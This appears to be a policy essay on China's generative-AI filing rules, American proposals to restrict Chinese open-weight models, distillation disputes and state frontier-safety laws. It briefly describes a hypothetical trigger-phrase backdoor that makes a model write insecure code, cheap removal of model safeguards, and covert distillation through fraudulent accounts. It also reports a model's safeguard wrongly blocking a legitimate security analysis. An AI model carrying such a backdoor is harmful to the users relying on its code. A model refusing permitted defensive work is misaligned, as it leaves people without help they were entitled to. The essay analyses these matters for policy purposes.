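The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, reviews AI services under several overlapping sets of rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces them from a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms to new rules for AI companions. The most important is a 2023 regulation on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. It requires a filing from any provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. Companies that use generative AI only internally are exempt.

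A developer that wants to offer its own model to the public goes through these stages:

1. It files a description of its algorithm with the CAC's national office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the system a "dual filing" because this step is separate from the generative AI filing.
2. It tests the model and writes a security assessment.
3. It submits the model to the CAC's provincial office, which recommends successful applicants to the national authorities for a further review.
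4. After approval, it must display the model's name and filing number in its product.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model only has to register with the local office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026).

The review mostly concerns what the model writes. China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed thresholds in February 2024 in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination, copyright infringement and inaccurate answers. The developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000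 questions must be acceptable.

The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making its model avoid these subjects altogether.

In February 2026, Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving each applicant individual guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Only 64 generative AI services had completed the filing process by December 2023, and 302 by December 2024 (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). Another 446 followed in 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By the end of February 2026 the total was 796, with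 a further 481 apps registered locally. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 72 more filings for March and April, which brings the total to 868.

These figures show that many Chinese firms can pass the review. Local registration spares small firms much of the fixed cost, but they then depend on another company's approved model.

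### Foreign models in the approval system

Like India's list of approved solar panels, the filing system favours domestic producers without naming any country, although its rules formally apply to all developers. In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign device makers would face a "difficult and long process" to use their own models, and a simple one if they used approved Chinese models, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024).

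Most foreign companies have taken the simple route of using a Chinese company's model. In November 2025 the voice assistant in Mercedes-Benz cars became the first large model from a foreign-owned company to win approval in Beijing. It runs on Skylark, a model from Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video platform (Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025)). Samsung has arranged to put models from ModelBest, a Beijing start-up, in several of its phones (KrASIA's *ModelBest's on-device AI model is coming to Samsung smartphones* (2026)).

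The exception is Apple, whose AI features the CAC approved in July 2026 along with those of Samsung and five Chinese phone makers, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). Apple had trained its own model for China with help from Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which would make it the first foreign company with permission to offer its own model there, according to AsiaOne's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026), a Reuters report. Apple's features also use Alibaba's Qwen model. No American frontier model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, appears to have won approval.

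Apple's filing number contains a date in June 2025, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). If its application entered the system then, the review took about 13 months, compared with Beijing's average of two. Apple launched Apple Intelligence in America in October 2024 and in the EU six months later. It launched in China by accident in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*. The planned release there was not due until December 2026, and TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) notes that it would leave out Apple's newest version of Siri.

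The delay protected Chinese phone makers as well as AI developers. Huawei and others were already selling phones with AI assistants, and Apple lost ground to them. A foreign firm with less at stake in China might have given up.

### American companies also withhold their models

American models are missing from China partly because of Chinese rules and partly because American companies restrict access. OpenAI does not offer its services there, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers who accessed its models from the mainland. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using Claude, wherever they operate.

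ChatGPT and Claude are unavailable in China partly because OpenAI and Anthropic choose not to offer them there, so they would remain unavailable even if China abolished its review. If the companies reversed that decision, they would still face the firewall and the filing process. Since removing either obstacle alone would change little, nobody can say how much protection the Chinese rules provide by themselves. Chinese AI firms are shielded from competition at home partly by their American competitors' own decisions.

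The separation is incomplete in practice. In November 2026, TechNode carried a report that ByteDance, one of China's leading AI developers, was restricting its employees' access to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, even for those who paid for access themselves. Some of its engineers had evidently found a way to use American models and thought they were worth paying for.

### How strong a counterexample is China?

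Chinese firms' share of foreign markets is the best evidence that protection did not weaken them. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Developers also base more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, and a growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups use Chinese open-weight models.

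China leads in free downloads, but American companies earn far more because they keep most of their best models closed and charge for access. In April 2026 Chan judged that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the American frontier. China therefore leads in open-weight models partly because the strongest potential competitors are not released openly.

The argument for crediting protection with China's AI progress is that Chinese internet companies earned large profits in a market without Google or Facebook, and some of that money now pays for AI. This resembles the infant-industry argument, with AI as a later benefit of sheltering search and social media. It fits Tencent and ByteDance fairly well. It fits Alibaba less well, because most of Alibaba's profit has come from online shopping, where China let eBay and Amazon compete and both lost. It also doesn't fit DeepSeek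 well, because the company, whose cheap and capable models surprised American investors in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund.

Protection alone is not enough to build a strong AI industry. Iran blocked many of the same American websites in 2009 but has no AI industry comparable to China's, although sanctions have also held it back.

### Other explanations for China's success

Protection has removed the foreign rivals of China's AI companies but left many domestic ones. Economists expect protection to weaken firms because it removes competition, but competition in China remains strong. People founded 55,000 generative AI companies there in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026). Most will probably never train a large model, but several well-funded companies do. When DeepSeek released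 a very cheap model in May 2024, its larger competitors cut their prices within weeks, and Alibaba reduced the price of one model by 97%. Detroit's carmakers faced no comparable price competition when limits on Japanese cars gave them room to raise prices.

There are so many competitors partly because the market is so large. CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) records that China has more internet users than any other country. In January 2026, the leading models from Beijing alone had 1.439 billion accounts (Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026)). That is more than China's population, so many people must have accounts with several services.

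China has enough potential customers for several developers to each recover the fixed cost of training a model, whereas a small country that closed its market might not have enough for even one.

Chinese developers have also had access to foreign ideas, even where foreign services were blocked. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Meta gave away the software that many developers use to train models, and later gave away models of its own. Chinese researchers also contribute a great deal. Chan reports that they made up as much as half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference.

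Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a more advanced one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale through disguised accounts. Chan takes the accusations seriously but thinks that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese firms' published research shows real innovation. Either way, these firms were learning from the foreign frontier. Zheng and Wang found that losing access to it was harmful, which suggests that the firewall would have done more damage if it had blocked research as effectively as it blocked social networks.

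China's national and local governments also fund AI. A new $138 billion national venture capital fund lists robots and other physical uses of AI among its main targets. In July 2026 Wuhan proposed to pay part of companies' costs for running AI models when they develop AI agents, and to subsidise consumer devices that contain agents (Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026)). Ma (2024), in *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty*, finds that the central government's rules both restrict and support the industry, while local governments' rules mainly support it. City subsidies helped Chinese solar firms a great deal, but there is less evidence of their effect on AI. Lack of money is still a handicap. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

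### American chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chan argues that Chinese developers, short of computing power, had to put much more effort into efficiency than American ones did. One method is to divide a model into parts, called experts, and use only a few of them at a time. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion to process each token, so it needs roughly an eighteenth of the computation it would need if it used them all. Another method is to store each parameter less precisely. Using 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 reduces the memory the model needs by three-quarters, but the model loses some quality if the developer does this badly.

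These savings made Chinese models cheap to run, which is a large part of their appeal abroad. But the chip shortage still hurt Chinese firms overall. Chan lists chip smuggling and the use of foreign data centres among the ways they have kept up, and they would not go to such trouble if having fewer chips made them stronger.

The controls have had a different effect on Chinese chipmakers, because an American export ban shields them from competition just as a Chinese import ban would. Before 2023 the American company Nvidia had at least 90% of China's market for AI chips. By 2025 Chinese firms had nearly 41%, and Huawei accounted for about half of that. Chinese AI developers have to use slower chips as a result. Chan expects the controls to slow China's AI in the near term but perhaps speed up its chip industry in the longer term. The chip industry is therefore a better test of protection than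 the AI developers are, and it has not yet caught up with Nvidia.

Most of these causes operated in China at the same time, so it is hard to measure their separate effects. Domestic competition, a huge market and foreign research seem the most important, since they account for both the number of strong firms and how quickly those firms learned. China's record shows that protected firms don't always become uncompetitive. It is much weaker evidence that the same barriers would produce competitive firms in a country without the other conditions.

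### What the system costs China

Censorship is a continuing expense for every provider. A firm has to maintain filters, monitor its model's output and keep up with changes in what the authorities will tolerate. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains that some providers must also verify each user's identity, for instance through a phone number or identity card.

In the first phase of an enforcement campaign that began in April 2026, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products. The campaign targeted faults such as missing filings and weak filters. Merits & Tree notes that Huawei responded by checking for filing numbers in its app store. Large companies can handle the compliance work more easily than small ones, so the rules probably favour established firms within China, even though so many new firms have gained approval.

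Chinese businesses that use AI lose access to the most capable models. The loss is small for a shop that needs a chatbot to answer customers, because a cheap domestic model will do. It is larger for a software company, as reports about ByteDance's engineers suggest. Consumers have also lost, among other things, more than two years of AI features on their iPhones.

The effect of foreign distrust is harder to measure. In early 2025 Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices, and Italy's data protection regulator blocked the company's chatbot. Chan adds that American government testers have found Chinese models easier to trick into giving dangerous answers. Buyers may also worry that a model trained to satisfy the CAC will give them censored answers.

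Publishing a model's weights reduces this distrust, because customers can run the model on their own computers and keep their data away from China. They can also retrain it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a DeepSeek model it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the original avoided. But a downloaded model earns its developer nothing directly, so Chinese firms have won foreign users partly by giving up revenue. Americans who want to restrict Chinese models in return can also point to China's closed market.

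### The draft export controls of October 2026

China's commerce ministry has also moved to limit AI exports, proposing controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, an October 2026 article published by AsiaOne, reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas. The draft does not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and it offers simplified licensing for new open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

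Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

Under the draft, nothing would change for a Brazilian firm that sends questions to a model on a server in China, but a Chinese cloud company might need a licence to install a restricted model in a data centre in São Paulo. This could slow Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, which have been expanding their AI services in emerging markets.

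The effect on open-weight models will depend on how easily the ministry grants the simplified licences. Even a short delay matters because models go out of date within months. A refusal would also damage the main selling point of Chinese models, that customers need no one's permission to use them. The American order of June 2026 gave Chinese firms a chance to advertise that advantage. A foreign business can keep running a Chinese model it has already downloaded, but under the new controls it could no longer be sure of getting the next version.

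## American proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a cheap and capable open-weight model, in July 2026. Within a week, American officials were discussing sanctions on Chinese AI developers and limits on the use of their models. As of early December, the government had mainly restricted its own use of Chinese AI. The Pentagon and its contractors may not use it, and civilian agencies may not use DeepSeek's products. Other American businesses can still download a Chinese model and build on it.

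A general ban on Chinese open-weight models would shield American developers from foreign competition, so it would be protectionist even if its purpose were security. Supporters argue that Chinese firms built the models with stolen technology, that the models are dangerous, and that free models leave American companies too little profit to pay for frontier research.

### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot said K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Even sceptics thought K3 roughly matched the best public models of early 2026 (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*), which would put it several months behind the frontier.

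Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) put K3's cost at 40% less than leading models'. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) put it at half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can mislead, because a cheaper model may need more tokens to finish the same job. For example, a model at half the price that uses 50% more tokens saves its user only 25%.

Six days after the release, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He also alleged that Moonshot had used a platform designed to avoid detection and had reached export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Stout reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions and said that "open source is not open season on American IP".

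Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, and argued that distillation is common in both China and the United States. American officials accept some distillation. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios calls its legitimate use "vital" and condemns only large-scale, covert copying of proprietary technology.

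The public evidence about K3 itself is weak. Just Security quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed much to K3's training. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been trained using OpenAI's.

The evidence of earlier distillation is more specific. Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September, the FBI and two other federal agencies accused major Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" theft (Lyngaas, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*). Chinese firms have probably distilled American models on a large scale, but nobody has publicly shown how much this contributed to K3's quality.

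### What has and has not become law

ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that American officials had discussed procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings that would discourage businesses from using Chinese models without banning them. The Commerce Department had also looked at putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed foreign organisations with certain products without a licence. Other ideas included a national emergency declaration, disclosure requirements, and letters from financial regulators.

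The clearest legal ban applies to the Pentagon and its contractors. Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 bars them from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case, for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

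The Department of Homeland Security signed an order on 24 July 2026, made public only in October, that requires civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that agencies must also stop buying them, and that both requirements cover other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", though agencies can request exceptions. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

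Two bills would go further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar every federal agency from using models by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on them. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require the Pentagon to prohibit models associated with ten named companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The prohibition would also cover "derivative models", which others have substantially derived from the restricted ones.

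| Measure | Whom it would bind or punish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026, section 1532 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Law since December 2025 |
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | Federal civilian agencies | Issued in July 2026, published in October |
| Senate defence bill for 2027, section 1651 | The Pentagon | Not law in mid-November |
| China FIREWALL Act | All federal agencies | Introduced on 1 October; not law in mid-October |
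| Bill against "model extraction" | Foreign firms that copy closed American models | House committee approved it in April |
| Entity Listing over distillation | Chinese developers | None by mid-October |

Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the 2027 defence bill and a Senate committee had approved the Senate's. On 17 November, Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill. Neither the defence bill nor the FIREWALL Act appears to have become law by early December.

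Diplomacy has slowed some of these measures. A government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the October order discriminatory and said it covered Chinese AI companies in general, although the order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. The ministry also protested against recent American sanctions over trade secrets but did not name the companies involved, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

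### How much Americans use Chinese models

Nobody has a reliable count of the American companies that use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP spent seven months investigating the models and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. Their joint report, published on 20 November, found that American companies already use the models widely but that much of this use is hard to track.

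The most detailed public figures on the use of Chinese open-weight models come from OpenRouter, an American service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through a single account. *State of AI* (2025), by researchers from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed about 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2% of a week's tokens in late 2024 but nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13% over the year.

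These percentages do not measure Chinese models' share of the American market, because less than half of the spending on OpenRouter came from North America. OpenRouter's traffic is also tiny compared with the whole market. Google reported in October 2025 that it alone was processing more than 1,300 trillion tokens a month.

OpenRouter's data probably exaggerate the Chinese share because they omit customers who pay OpenAI, Anthropic or Google directly. But they also omit companies that run a downloaded Chinese model on their own servers, which has the opposite effect. Counting tokens rather than dollars gives cheap models more weight, and people used more than half of the open-weight tokens for role-play, which is weak evidence of what banks or software firms do. The figures, which predate K3, are better evidence that developers who can switch easily have been trying Chinese models.

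### The argument from stolen technology

If Moonshot did use fraudulent accounts to copy Fable, Anthropic has a legitimate grievance. That would not by itself justify the government stopping a Texas software company from using K3, let alone banning models from Chinese developers whom nobody has accused.

A ban on users would also be a weak punishment for an open-weight developer. The developer earns nothing from a download, so it would lose no revenue directly if downloads were blocked. It would lose influence, some customers for its paid services, and the chance to sell something later to people who download the model. Sanctions on the developer would affect it more. A 2022 law already lets the government sanction foreigners for stealing trade secrets, and the government first used it in February 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual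 Property Theft*. The extraction bill that a House committee approved in April would add a process designed for AI. Its sponsor calls extraction "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion", as quoted in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

Just Security argued against a ban and proposed that companies take complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude products that infringe American intellectual property. This process would require evidence and give the accused a hearing. But in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's power covers physical articles, not data sent over the internet. Congress would probably have to change the law before the commission could act against a downloaded model.

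Stout thinks the developers of closed models should stop distillation themselves, because they can see how customers create accounts, pay and write their queries. He argues that protecting these developers from competition would weaken their incentive to fix their security. In October Anthropic announced defences that prevent users from altering a conversation's history, detect bulk copying, and make suspicious accounts pay more. Zhou reports that, according to Anthropic, these measures cut extractable reasoning by 90–99%, with fewer than one false alarm in 1,000. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, suggested that such defences make government action less urgent.

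A separate article in Just Security disagrees, arguing that technical defences cannot deter Chinese laboratories without sanctions and Entity Listings. Anthropic warned that copiers would move to less protected services, and called on other providers to adopt similar defences. Better defences and penalties for proven copying can work together, and both leave American businesses free to use models that are already public.

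### The argument from security

The House committees compare Chinese models with telephone network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress heard in 2012 that the equipment was dangerous, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Replacing it later required a $5 billion federal programme. The committees fear that AI models will be harder to remove, since people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

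A business can keep its data away from China by running a Chinese model on its own servers, but the model could still have hidden flaws. For example, a developer could train it to write insecure code only in response to a phrase that ordinary tests might never include. This is a good reason to keep untrusted models out of weapons, power grids and other critical systems. The possible harm is much smaller for a shop that uses a model to sort customer complaints.

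Criminals can also misuse open-weight models against businesses that don't use them. In the autumn of 2026 an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committees add that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from a powerful model by Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed out that a developer cannot revoke access to an open-weight model or update its safeguards after releasing it.

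An American ban on using Chinese models would do little about this danger because attackers would ignore it, and it might hurt defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with a closed American model. The model's safeguards wrongly classified the request as hacking and blocked it. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own servers.

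Powerful open-weight models from any country can be misused. Anthropic opposes a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but wants to prevent distillation by companies in "an authoritarian state seeking to overtake the US at the frontier". It also favours safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, which would address the risk of misuse regardless of a model's country of origin.

### The argument from investment

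Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan and now works at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow progress by discouraging investment in frontier models. Stout quotes his warning that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

The concern about investment resembles the case for patents. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion to train a model, which then earns $400 million a month until a free model catches up. With a nine-month lead, the laboratory earns $3.6 billion and makes a profit. If the lead shrinks to four months, it earns $1.6 billion and would have done better not to train the model.

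Suppose the United States, where the laboratory makes 60% of its earnings, bans the free model for those other five months. The laboratory then earns another $240 million a month, for a total of $2.8 billion, so training the model is worthwhile again. The extra $1.2 billion comes from American customers who would otherwise have switched to something cheaper. Whether the ban is good for the country depends on what the research is worth to everyone else.

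Stout replies that a free substitute is little threat if customers still want the frontier model, and if they don't, customers have decided that the frontier isn't worth its price. He sees a contradiction in saying both that the frontier is valuable and that open models will end investment in it. But research can be valuable to society even when its developer can't earn enough from it to cover the cost, which is why governments grant patents.

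His other reply is more convincing. Free software has often prospered because companies sold something that goes with it, as many cloud-computing businesses did with Linux. Nvidia has a similar reason to support open-weight models, since people need chips to run them. It has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. Chip profits could fund part of the development of frontier models, though they might not replace all that the closed laboratories spend.

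Even if the argument is right, it does not justify singling out China. A free American model of the same quality would reduce a closed laboratory's profits just as much. A ban on Chinese models would leave foreign customers free to switch to them, so it would protect only the American part of the laboratory's revenue.

### Can a free model be dumped?

Ball attributes China's release of open-weight models partly to "the normal Chinese strategy of aggressive exports". Other critics say that Chinese developers lose money on cheap models while the state supports them. Stout finds this complaint more plausible, but thinks a government that alleges dumping should have to prove it.

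Officials usually calculate a dumping margin by comparing a product's home price with its export price. This doesn't work for K3 because Moonshot publishes the model's weights free for everyone, so both prices are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Officials could use the cost of production instead, but a copy costs almost nothing to make, and the training cost per copy depends on the number of downloads. If training cost $500 million, the average would be $500,000 for 1,000 downloads and $500 for a million. A percentage duty on a free file would also raise nothing. Moonshot does charge customers to run K3 for them, but that is a service, and the WTO's anti-dumping rules cover only goods.

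Stout adds that the claim "nearly defeats itself" because a company that sells below cost to destroy its rivals must later raise prices to recover its losses, and a company that gives its product away would find this hard. American competition law requires a plaintiff to show that the company was likely to recover its losses, but anti-dumping law does not, so the objection would not defeat a trade case. It does help in judging whether Chinese firms are following a predatory strategy.

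Suppose a developer loses *L* a year for *T* years, then makes a profit of *P* a year for *N* years, with interest rate *r*. It breaks even when:

*P* = *L* × [(1 + *r*)^*T* − 1] / [1 − (1 + *r*)^−*N*]

If a company loses $500 million a year for three years and interest is 10%, it then needs a profit of about $269 million a year for ten years to recover its losses. If its advantage lasts only three years, it needs about $666 million a year. The three-year case is probably more realistic because AI models go out of date quickly.

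The free models a developer has already released limit what it can charge later. If the free model is worth $1 million a year to a customer and a new one is worth $1.2 million, the customer will pay no more than $200,000 a year for the upgrade. Other companies can also run the free model, which limits what the developer can charge for hosting it.

A developer can make money from a model it gives away. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, and until then anybody who wanted to use it had to go through Moonshot's service. A company can also keep its next model closed or sell related cloud services. The House committees say that "the monetization phase has begun", and cite new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

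Developers can plausibly recover some of their training costs with these methods, but ordinary software companies use them too. Recovering losses through monopoly prices would be much harder, because Chinese developers would have to drive out their American competitors, stop competing with one another, and prevent anyone from using the old models. The Chinese government might be willing to fund losses that the developers never recover. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". If influence is the motive, the relevant concern is dependence on China, and estimates of the developers' future profits do not measure it.

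### Who would pay for a ban

Restrictions would first hurt American start-ups that build products on Chinese models. A hypothetical company with $10 million in annual revenue spends $3 million on a Chinese model and $5 million on everything else, leaving a $2 million profit. If it had to use an American model at twice the price, it would lose $1 million a year. A competitor in Berlin could keep using the Chinese model and so charge less in both Germany and the United States.

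In a letter to the administration, nearly 200 start-ups said Chinese open-weight models had become a critical resource for small developers that cannot afford frontier models. Suhail Doshi, of the start-up Particle, predicted that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die". Doshi is an interested party, and his guess probably overstates the damage, since some firms could switch to American or European open-weight models. But the House committees themselves found that no American open-weight model can compete on price and performance.

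Sacks argues that restricting open-weight models would strengthen the leading laboratories at the expense of smaller companies. Those laboratories would face less pressure to cut prices, as American carmakers did when their Japanese rivals reached their export limit. A ban would therefore favour American developers over Chinese ones, and established American laboratories over the American start-ups that buy from them. American developers of open-weight models, such as Reflection AI, would also gain.

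In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter of 24 July, more than 250 companies and other organisations argue that open-weight models let businesses choose the right model for each job, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on a single provider. They also want the government to treat distillation as a legitimate technique and deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules.

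Many signatories would profit from this policy, including Nvidia and the cloud companies that rent out computers to run open models. OpenAI and Google also signed, although they sell closed models and might gain from a ban on Chinese competitors. Their signatures are weak evidence that they oppose such a ban, because the letter never mentions China and a company could support everything in it while still wanting to exclude Chinese models.

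American developers could also lose foreign customers. A ban would not remove Chinese models from Brazil or Germany, and if it led American developers to keep their prices high, more foreign businesses would choose Chinese models. Stout worries more that companies around the world will adopt Chinese chips along with Chinese software, which a ban would not prevent either.

A subsidy for American open-weight models would avoid many of the drawbacks of restricting Chinese ones, because businesses could keep using whichever model suited them. CEPA reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was considering ways to encourage American laboratories to release such models. The House committees also put an American alternative first among their recommendations. Taxpayers would pay for the subsidy, and the government might back the wrong companies.

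### Why a file is harder to ban than a car

The connected-vehicle rule, which keeps Chinese software out of American cars, is an obvious template for a ban on Chinese AI, but such a ban would be harder to enforce. Anyone can copy a model file from a website in another country, while a car has to pass through a port or come out of a factory, and its owner has to register it.

The security arguments also differ, because a carmaker can change a car's software remotely after selling it, whereas Moonshot cannot alter a copy of K3 that runs on somebody else's server. Such a copy therefore avoids one danger of connected cars, but Moonshot also cannot repair a fault in it.

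An Entity Listing restricts what Americans supply to the listed company, not what they obtain from it, so it would not stop downloads. Hugging Face used Zhipu's model to investigate the July attack when Zhipu was already on the list. Stout notes that an emergency order against a free model file would face another obstacle, because the law that gives the president emergency economic powers exempts "informational materials". Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

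Congress could pass a new law to restrict Chinese models, as it did for TikTok in 2024. That law made app stores and hosting companies subject to fines if they kept distributing the app, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025. A similar law for AI models could apply to websites such as Hugging Face and to cloud companies that sell access to Chinese models.

Rules for hosting companies would most affect the largest models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Just holding them in memory requires at least eight chips with 192 gigabytes each, and few small companies own such a machine. Most would have to rent one or pay a cloud company to run the model. Smaller Chinese models fit on an ordinary laptop, so the government would have little chance of finding them.

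The Commerce Department could also forbid a Chinese company to sell its services or updates, as it did with the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky in 2024. Losing updates would affect a downloaded model less than antivirus software, which soon becomes useless without them. The model would keep working as well as before, although newer models would gradually overtake it.

Restrictions are easiest to enforce in government contracts, because a supplier that lies about its software can lose the contract. Even there, a restriction needs a definition of a Chinese model. The Senate's defence bill would cover models that developers derive from Chinese ones through fine-tuning, merging or distillation. If an American company trains its model partly on answers from Alibaba's Qwen, and another company retrains that model, the second company may not know that Qwen was involved. The cost of tracing models'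 origins would favour large contractors over small ones, as with the rule on car software.

### Warnings instead of a ban

The government could discourage businesses from using Chinese models without banning them. CEPA says Ball advocates official guidance that would add "regulatory risk" to their use, while Stout says Ball was predicting what the administration might do. Under such guidance, a bank warned by its regulator would worry about fines, lawsuits or a later ban, and its lawyers might tell it to choose another model.

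Suppose a Chinese model saves a bank $2 million a year, but having to replace it suddenly would cost $15 million. If the bank thinks there is a 10% chance each year of having to do so, the expected cost is $1.5 million a year and it keeps the model. If a government warning raises its estimate to 20%, the expected cost becomes $3 million a year and the bank switches, so the government has kept out a foreign product without passing a law.

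Warnings are sometimes the right response. Intelligence agencies may know of a danger before they can prove it in public, and a business can ignore a warning that does not fit its circumstances, which it could not do with a ban. But Stout objects that deliberately creating regulatory risk would be protectionism without the usual burden of proof. The duties on Indian solar panels required official findings of dumping, subsidies and injury, and the connected-vehicle rule went through a public draft. If the only obstacle were a regulator's informal advice to a bank, neither a Chinese developer nor an American start-up that relied on its model would have a comparable finding to contest.

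## Safety laws for frontier AI developers in America

While federal officials argued about Chinese models, three states passed safety laws that apply to AI developers from any country. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Critics say the large American laboratories support such laws because the laws burden their rivals more.

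### What the laws require

The three laws share much of their wording. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", defined as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

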